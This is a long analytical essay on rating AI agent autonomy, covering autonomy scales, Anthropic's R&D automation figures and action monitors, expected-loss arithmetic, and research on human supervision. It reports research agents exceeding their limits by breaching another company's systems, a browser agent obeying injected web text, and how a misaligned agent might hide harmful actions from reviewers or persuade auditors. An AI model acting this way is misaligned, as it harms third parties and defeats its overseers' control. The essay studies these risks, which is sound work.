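Anthropic's study covers one company's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agents from many developers, as they stood at the end of 2025. It rates autonomy by Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator (Level 1) to observer (Level 5).

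| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | One product in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent: 2 to 4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet: 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents, while staff set them up | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot Breeze: 1 to 3 |
| The same workflow agents, once running | 13 | Often 3 to 5 | HubSpot Breeze: 5 when events trigger it automatically |

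A single autonomy level for a workflow agent can mislead because the agent's autonomy can change between setup and operation. An employee sets up a HubSpot agent by filling in templates and choosing what it may do, and makes nearly all the decisions at this stage. By default, the agent needs approval for its actions, but once it runs in the background, a change in a customer record can trigger it, and it may act without anyone approving or watching. The autonomy of chat products varies from one request to the next. The same ChatGPT window can answer a question at Level 1 or carry out actions on the web at Level 4, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not anticipate which requests have real consequences.

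These differences come more from product design than from the underlying model. Nearly all 30 agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Breeze supports only OpenAI models. A Breeze agent at Level 5 and an ordinary ChatGPT conversation at Level 1 therefore both use OpenAI models. The model versions may differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with developers being able to set autonomy separately from capability.

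Staufer and colleagues rated the agents from public documents and demonstrations, without testing how they behave. The ratings therefore describe designed autonomy, and a browser agent rated Level 5 might still get stuck on most websites. The researchers asked every developer for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also excludes products below Level 2 autonomy, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all AI products work with little human involvement.

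Some products may leave people with even less control than Level 5, where Feng and colleagues give the observer an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including Breeze, although all four can run autonomously. These agents may have an undocumented off-switch, but a customer would want to know before leaving one unattended.

### Whether full autonomy has arrived

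In 2025, Morris and colleagues still marked Level 5 of their scale, fully autonomous AI, as "not yet unlocked". By the end of that year, several products had reached the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale. Both can be true because the two scales have different requirements for their top level.

A Breeze agent that updates customer records overnight has no user to consult, which is enough for Feng and colleagues to count it as highly autonomous. But it works mostly within a company's own databases and tools, whereas Morris and colleagues describe general systems that behave well unsupervised.

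Perplexity's Comet is closer to their example of an autonomous personal assistant. The browser carries out a user's request across the web, with little opportunity for the user to intervene. But in 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. People cannot safely give an assistant with this flaw unsupervised access to their email and bank accounts.

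Level 5 may already be unlocked for narrow, repetitive office work. Morris and colleagues use "unlocked" to mean successfully deployed and adopted, and people have adopted products that run without their involvement. For a general assistant, "not yet unlocked" remains the better description, because developers have granted full autonomy before anyone has shown that it works acceptably.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

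AI companies have strong reasons to use agents as independently as they can in their own research, so their records are a good place to look for full autonomy. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal to track the automation of AI research task by task, as economists do for ordinary jobs. It has six automation levels (AL):

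- AL0: AI adds nothing to the task.
- AL1: AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking things up.
- AL2, "assists": AI speeds up parts of the task, but the human does most of the driving and reviews everything.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large chunks under close direction, and the human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
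- AL5, "autonomous": AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Work that an AI system "leads" is still supervised by definition, though the word suggests full independence. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. Claude might read the logs, form a theory, run tests and write a fix, while the researcher tells it to drop an unpromising idea and approves the fix at the end. That would be AL4, whereas AL5 would require Claude to notice the problem, decide that it was worth solving and put the fix into use without her. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the researcher in the AL4 example is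 a consultant or an approver, depending on how much advice she gives.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may not be entirely due to greater capability. AL3 and AL4 differ largely in how closely a person directs the work. Since more than 64 percent of the work was at AL3 in August, researchers could move much of it into AL4 just by giving broader instructions and checking less often. The index measures exercised autonomy in one company, and better models and greater trust can both increase it.

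The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its use of the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the models overrate their own contributions, the 26 percent figure is too high. The trend would be less affected if the February ratings were equally inflated, but a newer model might judge differently.

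Anthropic's earlier assessment of its AI research, in a February 2026 risk report, relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Work records avoid some of these weaknesses. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, who may eventually be able to check the rest.

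Much of the supervision at Anthropic is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in a month across the more than one billion decisions the company analysed. A second system reviewed what the agents had done and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. At AL4, a person may approve the finished work after seeing only a small fraction of the steps behind it.

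### Agents that exceed what people granted

Claude Code mostly does less on its own than its users allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that did more than they were allowed to in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

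No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI said they had acted without malicious intent and "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", Fortune (2026) reported in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it.

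OpenAI shares the blame for how far this went. It had seen some of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. It also ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its released products. Most of the account comes from OpenAI. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

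The incident also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published its account in late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

An autonomy rating would have revealed little about the danger at Hugging Face. The agents were working without a user to consult, so they were close to the top of Feng and colleagues' scale before anything went wrong, and just as close while they were inside another company's systems. They exceeded the limit on where they could act and with whom they could communicate. A rating of their affordances would have recorded that limit, since they officially had no internet access, but it would not have shown whether they would keep to it.

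A capability rating would have been more informative, because a weaker model with the same tendency would probably have failed to get out. But it would not have identified which agents would try. Some agents that came across the unauthorised messages refused to join in, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Those that continued were not necessarily more skilled. At least one recognised that it was attacking a third party, possibly outside its intended scope, and considered continuing anyway because that might solve the task.

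Whether an agent stays within its granted autonomy is therefore a further property of the model, and training can change it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. It is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. Morris and colleagues assume good behaviour at their Level 5, but staying within granted autonomy matters just as much at lower levels. For example, a clerk's power to approve payments is of little use if the invoice agent will look for another way to pay when she refuses.

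Whether a model keeps within its limits also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the released ChatGPT. A model that keeps within its limits in a product may not do so in a laboratory test with the safeguards off, so a score for this property would have to specify the set-up, just as a capability score has to specify the amount of help.

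## Whether the same model is more dangerous at a higher autonomy level

The main practical argument for rating autonomy separately is that risk depends jointly on a system's capability, autonomy, affordances and setting. If that is right, a capability score alone misstates the risk.

A test of whether autonomy itself adds danger has to keep the model, the tools and the job the same and change only how much people are involved.

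### Arguments for stopping short of full autonomy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described four types of system that could all be far more intelligent than people. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad aims in the world. A tool, like ordinary software, does not pursue goals of its own. The oracle, genie and sovereign differ roughly in autonomy. Bostrom thought that an oracle would be the easiest to confine but that it could still be dangerous, because its owner could use the answers to gain power and readers could be manipulated by the answers.

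Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the agents that companies sell today. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. For nine of the values, they judged that risk rises as people hand over control. For example, if a model only displays text, a wrong answer stays on the screen, but an agent that takes many steps can act on that answer by using the wrong tool and then make further errors. For the other five values, including efficiency, more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

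Their evidence is a set of judgements about published claims, and some of their examples vary more than the level of autonomy. For example, they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. That danger comes first from access to the account, since an agent without access could not lose the money even if nobody supervised it.

Another of their examples isolates the effect of autonomy better. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The computers and bombers would have been the same without those people, so the example shows how much a human check can matter, although few agents make decisions in which one mistake could start a nuclear war.

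*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* is less absolute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned, and its capabilities are significantly limited. A program that plays a game inside a sealed simulation might meet all three conditions, but the effects of an assistant with its own email account would not be wholly contained.

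The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls systems with only one of these properties the least problematic. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable at one game). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and take major effort to manage. He wants nobody to build systems with high levels of all three until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

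Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch. They can now do this only for short programs and simple properties.

Counting properties such as autonomy, generality and capability quickly identifies the most worrying systems, but it ranks the rest poorly. A self-driving car is autonomous and capable, and an expert chatbot that answers any question is general and capable. Each has two of the properties, but the car might hit a pedestrian, while the chatbot might help someone make a weapon. Keeping the chatbot's autonomy low would do little to reduce that risk.

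In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose giving up agency instead of capability. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It would learn to explain and predict, while agents learn to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues worry about goals because almost any goal can give an agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power, and because a developer may specify the goal badly or the agent may learn a slightly different one.

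Whether a system has goals is separate from how much autonomy it has. An ordinary agent whose user approves every step has low autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, but its training may have given it goals that its user would reject. A Scientist AI, by contrast, could have high autonomy without pursuing any goals. One of its proposed uses is as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action another agent proposes and blocks the action if the chance is too high, and it could do this without human supervision.

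Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world, since an election forecast might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They present this as a research plan, and its safety depends on showing that the trained system has no hidden goals.

They also list ways to make an ordinary agent safer: narrow its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, reduce how far ahead it can plan, or have a trustworthy system check what it does. Only the check resembles lowering an autonomy level. The others reduce the agent's capability or affordances, so a developer who cannot have people watch an agent still has several ways to reduce the risk.

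### A worked example of expected losses

A simple formula shows what happens when autonomy changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose an agent takes many similar actions a day, such as paying invoices:

expected daily loss = *N* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *c*) × *H*

*N* is the number of actions, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, and *H* is the average loss from a harmful action that is carried out. A person reviews a share *r* of the actions and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones reviewed. Capability mainly affects *p*, autonomy mainly affects *r*, and affordances and setting mainly affect *H*. The numbers below are invented, and *N* is always 1,000.

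| System and work | Chance of harm | Loss per harm | Loss with no review | Loss if a person reviews everything and catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, small payments | 0.001 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Better system, small payments | 0.0002 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Better system, large payments | 0.0002 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

In every row, the same system loses five times as much without review. A capability score could not show this difference, because the system makes the same number of mistakes with or without review.

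The better system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the weaker one. If it did the same work with no review, it would lose $2,000 a day, the same as the weaker system loses with full review. A large enough gain in capability can therefore make up for a loss of supervision. But companies tend to give better systems more important work. Once this one handles large payments alone, it loses $20,000 a day, twice the weaker system's highest daily loss. The increase comes partly from autonomy and partly from the larger payments.

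The company can also choose which payments to review. Suppose 90 percent of the weaker system's harmful payments are among the 100 that go to new suppliers. A clerk who checks only those 100, and again catches 80 percent of the harmful ones, prevents 72 percent of the losses. The company then loses $2,800 a day, compared with $2,000 if the clerk checks all 1,000. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would obscure how well this works, because nine out of ten payments still go through unchecked.

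Review can also do harm, which the formula leaves out. If the clerk wrongly blocks 1 percent of good payments and each delay costs $500, full review adds about $5,000 a day in losses. Review would still cut the weaker system's daily loss from $10,000 to about $7,000. But it would raise the better system's daily loss on small payments from $2,000 to about $5,400, so more autonomy would reduce the total loss there. The same model is therefore more dangerous at a higher autonomy level wherever reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, but not in every case.

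### When the average is misleading

The weaker system without review makes one harmful payment a day on average. If its mistakes are independent, ten or more on the same day would be extremely rare. But copies of one model share their flaws, so their mistakes can happen together. The agent might make no harmful payments for 99 days and then make 100 on the next, when a supplier changes its invoice format. The expected loss is still $10,000 a day, but the company loses $1 million in one day, which could bankrupt it.

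Shared flaws also make review less dependable. A clerk may catch all 100 mistakes or miss them all, depending on whether they understand the new format. If there is an 80 percent chance that the clerk understands it, the expected daily loss is $2,000, as before, but on one bad day in five the full $1 million is still lost. Repetition can also help, because a clerk who notices one strange payment may stop the rest.

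The formula fails more seriously if the agent causes harm on purpose. The catch rate of 80 percent comes from accidental mistakes, which the agent doesn't try to hide. A misaligned agent could choose the harmful actions that reviewers are worst at noticing, or wait until it can act without review. If reviewers caught only 5 percent of these actions, the expected loss would be $9,500 a day, while the company still believed it was $2,000.

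For a misaligned superintelligence, nobody knows what values to use for *p* or *c*, and *H* could include human extinction. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk before taking it if the possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. That is a reasonable case for caution about the most capable agents. But it does not settle how much benefit people should give up to avoid a risk they cannot estimate, and it gives little guidance on ordinary agents, such as one that pays invoices.

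### Which risks depend on autonomy

Some dangers depend much more on autonomy than others:

| Risk | Effect of more autonomy | What remains when people stay closely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Strong: fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does damage | Mistakes that reviewers miss |
| Misalignment | Strong: more chances to act on unwanted goals | Deceptive advice, and actions disguised to get approval |
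| Misuse | Mixed: less work for the person doing harm | Dangerous knowledge, which the person can act on |
| Persuasion | Mixed: one person can run many conversations | Influence over anyone who talks to the system |
| Job displacement | Moderate: easier to replace a whole job | Fewer workers needed because each gets more done |

Accidents fit the formula best. Autonomy affects them most when an action is hard to reverse, because people can still fix reversible mistakes when they review them afterwards. The risk from misalignment depends on autonomy for a similar reason, but supervision protects against it less reliably because the system may be working against the supervisor.

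In cases of misuse, the person supervising the model wants the harm. If he asks for a recipe for a chemical weapon and approves every step, his close supervision makes the outcome worse. His approvals don't count as review in the formula, because he will never block what he asked for. Another party, such as the company that provides the model, has to block the request.

Keep the Future Human argues that AI can be dangerous even when it remains a tool under human control. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon now has to find a team of chemists, pay them and convince them to do something plainly wrong. A capable model could provide the same skill without needing to be persuaded. Aguirre adds that people can probably remove the safety measures from a model released for anyone to modify, so he wants strong limits on public release. More autonomy would still help the criminal, who could leave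 an agent to order ingredients, but for some weapons the knowledge may be the hardest part to get.

How dangerous a system is can depend more on which capabilities it has than on its autonomy. Morris and colleagues warn that it may be dangerous for a system to acquire strong chemical engineering knowledge before strong ethical reasoning. A detailed capability profile would show that imbalance, unlike a single capability level or an autonomy level.

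### Persuasion without any tools

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what an AI system can do with text alone. The study, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the AI or a human tried to persuade. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

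The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
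|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group's average, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

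In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 15 minutes of attention, which few voters would do. The study shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts in a text conversation, but it gives weaker evidence about lasting influence on society.

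The AI had no email, bank account or access to other systems, so it could affect people only through what it wrote. How autonomous it was depends on whom one counts as its user. For the researchers who gave it a goal, it was working alone, because nobody approved its messages before participants read them. For the participants, it was much like an ordinary chatbot, answering each message and then waiting. The participants' view is the relevant one for someone who asks a chatbot about politics. She decides when to start and stop, but the conversation can still change her opinion.

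She is also the only reviewer in that conversation, and she may not be a good one. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Limiting the AI's output reduced its effect more clearly than coaching improved the debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, although nobody supervised it more closely. For this risk, limiting how much a system can write may help more than changing its autonomy level. It would also make chatbots less useful, since people often use them to get a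 lot of information quickly.

Persuasion can weaken supervision. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. The value of *c* in the formula would then depend partly on the system's capability. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of a weak model's harmful actions might catch far fewer of a more persuasive model's.

### Why jobs depend on adoption too

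An agent that does a whole job can replace the person who did it, but AI that only assists can also reduce employment. If an assistant doubles the output of ten translators, five can do the work that ten did before. The other five could lose their jobs, but all ten would stay if lower prices doubled the amount of translation customers want.

Keep the Future Human predicts that without full AGI, agents would replace far fewer whole jobs but would still probably displace many workers over a period of years. Even when a fully autonomous system is available, laws, customers or high prices can stop employers from adopting it. An autonomy level is therefore a better guide to which jobs are at risk than to how soon people will lose them.

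### One approval can make little difference

Feng and colleagues describe two money-making agents, one of which needs a user's approval. That approval may be a formality, so the example counts against relying on autonomy levels to judge risk. They used it to criticize the safety policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had at the time, which treated success at certain tasks without help as a sign of greater risk.

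The formula supports their point about approvals that cover little. If the clerk checks only one of the weaker system's 1,000 payments, chosen at random, the expected loss falls from $10,000 a day to $9,992. If he approves the whole day's payments with a single click, he has nominally reviewed them all but probably caught nothing. A user who is a fraudster will approve the payments however carefully he reads them.

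A single approval can still matter a great deal if it covers the most dangerous step. Suppose the agent spends a week researching a new supplier, taking thousands of harmless steps, then asks permission to transfer $2 million. Nearly all the danger is in the transfer, so a manager who examines that request properly removes most of the risk. Both this agent and the one whose clerk approves requests without reading them are at Feng and colleagues' Level 4 because a user can refuse some of their actions, but the risk depends on which actions those are and whether the user would refuse them.

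When testing an agent for dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to grant every approval automatically, because this shows what the agent could do for a careless or malicious user. A company that claims its agent is safe because a person approves its actions would need separate evidence that the person would block harmful ones.

### The debate over "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that researchers who worried about superintelligent agents had overlooked a safer design. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, while the driver decides whether to follow it. A far more intelligent system could work the same way, calculating the best plan for a hospital or a company and leaving people to carry it out.

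Writers have since used "tool" in several senses. For Karnofsky, a tool shows its results and does not act on them. For Aguirre, a tool may act as long as people make the important decisions and guarantees limit what the system can do. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples of tools. An agent that books train tickets within a fixed budget could be a tool for Aguirre but not for Karnofsky.

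The best-known reply to Karnofsky is a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that agents have an economic advantage because a system that has to wait for a person is slower and costs more to run, so companies that let their systems act on their own will tend to beat those that don't. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how to use its computing power.

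The economic argument suggests that low autonomy may not last, though not that it is any less safe. Suppose that checking a payment takes two minutes and the clerk costs $50 an hour. Checking 1,000 payments a day then takes about 33 hours and costs about $1,667. Leaving aside wrongly blocked payments, full review of the weaker system prevents $8,000 of losses, well worth the cost. For the better system on small payments, it prevents only $1,600, which is less than the review costs. A sensible manager would stop the review even without pressure from competitors.

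That decision may be harmless while the payments stay small. If she later lets the agent handle large ones, full review would prevent $16,000 of losses a day, but by then the clerks may have moved to other work. She may also count only her own company's losses. If suppliers and customers bear nine-tenths of the damage from the weaker system, review saves the company $800 a day and costs it $1,667, so the company would drop the review even though the total losses would far exceed its savings.

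Users' behaviour so far is at least consistent with Branwen's economic argument. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, heavy users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers. But they may have done so because they found approval requests tiresome. Competition also does not always favour autonomy, since a hospital that let an unsupervised system treat patients could lose its insurance, and a bank that relied on one could lose its licence.

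Aguirre disputes the assumption that autonomy would help whoever grants it. He argues that a system too capable and independent to control would take power from its owner, so a race between the United States and China would only decide which country the superintelligence "gets first". This is a good reason not to race if the system is uncontrollable. The argument is weaker for an ordinary agent, whose owner gets the savings at once and may never see an accident.

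Branwen's argument about intelligence implies that people cannot give up agency without also losing some capability. Bengio and colleagues disagree, at least for science. They argue that a system can use its probability estimates to design useful experiments without pursuing a goal, and that human scientists could then run them. On their view, a laboratory that gave up agency would lose mainly speed. If Branwen is right, its system would also discover less, and the laboratory would face more pressure to switch to agents as its competitors improved.

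## Whether human supervision works at the lower autonomy levels

A lower autonomy level reduces risk only if the people it keeps involved notice bad actions and can stop them. The loss example used an invented figure, that a clerk catches 80 percent of the harmful payments he reviews. Research on people who supervise machines gives several reasons to expect a lower rate.

### What monitoring does to the person who monitors

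Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then depend on the operators for whatever they could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that this leaves operators to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect and send the process swinging around its target. He will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual, without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there isn't time for that in an emergency.

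Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person watching it has no good basis for overruling it.

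Unlike Bainbridge's operator, a clerk who approves payments knows when to look, because he receives a request each time. But he still needs the knowledge to judge the request. If he used to enter the invoices himself, he may remember that a certain supplier never bills in March. A successor who has only ever clicked "approve" won't know that. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about the plants of her time, whose monitors had learned the work by hand before automation, because later monitors could not be expected to have the same skills.

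Her remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A company that has clerks approve payments but never lets them practise the underlying work is likely to end up with approvers who can't tell a good payment from a bad one.

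### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a given function or also took on later ones, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The participants were students in all but four experiments.

The meta-analysis examined how well people and machines performed together while the automation worked, how well people did the job by hand after it broke down, how heavy their workload was, and how well they understood the situation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average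 was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine experiments). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. The same step separates the lawyer's summariser from the invoice agent. But at most three of the six experiments behind those figures measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The researchers also found no middle degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

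In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds for professionals doing complex work. They found little sign of it in the four experiments that did not use students, but only one of these measured performance after a breakdown.

Their own evidence comes mainly from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) asked licensed crews to carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with varying amounts of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance when something failed or change their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

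In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reanalysed older simulator studies. In one, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts identified 17 moments when an operator had probably lost track of what the plant was doing, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. In another study, automated procedures sped up routine work without affecting how people handled failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, so it is weaker evidence about trained crews.

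Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2020 experiment did not test their claim. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation fails, but in the simulator a valve failed while the software that guided the crew through its procedures kept working. Good software should help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference. It measured awareness by whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

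The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for agents. An invoice agent might help its clerk through a bank outage but leave him unable to cope when the agent itself misreads an invoice. The nuclear results are relevant to the outage, and the student experiments are relevant to the misreading. Even the student experiments are an imperfect guide, because they mainly tested complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than plausible mistakes.

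### How many errors people catch in an agent's work

In a broader 2024 study, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. Most of the systems helped with a single judgement and did not act by themselves. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily improve the work, though a reviewer could still be worth having if he prevents a single disaster.

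*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) has some of the few direct counts of errors that a person caught. In three X-ray experiments, a person worked with a lead agent and a group of other agents called cogs. The person detected 12 percent of the cogs' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. At a 12 percent catch rate, full review would cut the weaker system's daily loss in the earlier example only from $10,000 to $8,800.

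That comparison is probably unfair to the person, because the agents were also checking one another. In the second experiment, cogs catching errors that others had made accounted for 42 percent of corrections, the lead agent for 25 percent and the person for 8 percent. The person could not catch an error that an agent had already caught. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense, so each might have missed what the other caught.

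Checking is especially hard when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or defective with no outward sign. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked, and how confident they were. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it.

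Experienced programmers have a similar problem. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 of them described agents' code as difficult to review. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. This is reasonable if the tests cover what matters, but an agent that has misunderstood a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

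*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface made people faster at finding errors and more confident in their decisions, but not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have concluded that supervision had improved.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. Supervision helped, mainly because participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. But they became less aware of the dark patterns, worked harder mentally and felt less in control. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written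 plan and its actions on the screen, often missing actions as the screen changed.

Stopping an agent demands less of a supervisor than correcting it, because a person who senses that something is wrong can end the task without knowing what the trick was. But stopping leaves work unfinished, including some that would have been fine, so this kind of supervision suits a purchase better than a job with hundreds of odd-looking but harmless steps.

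### What an approval covers

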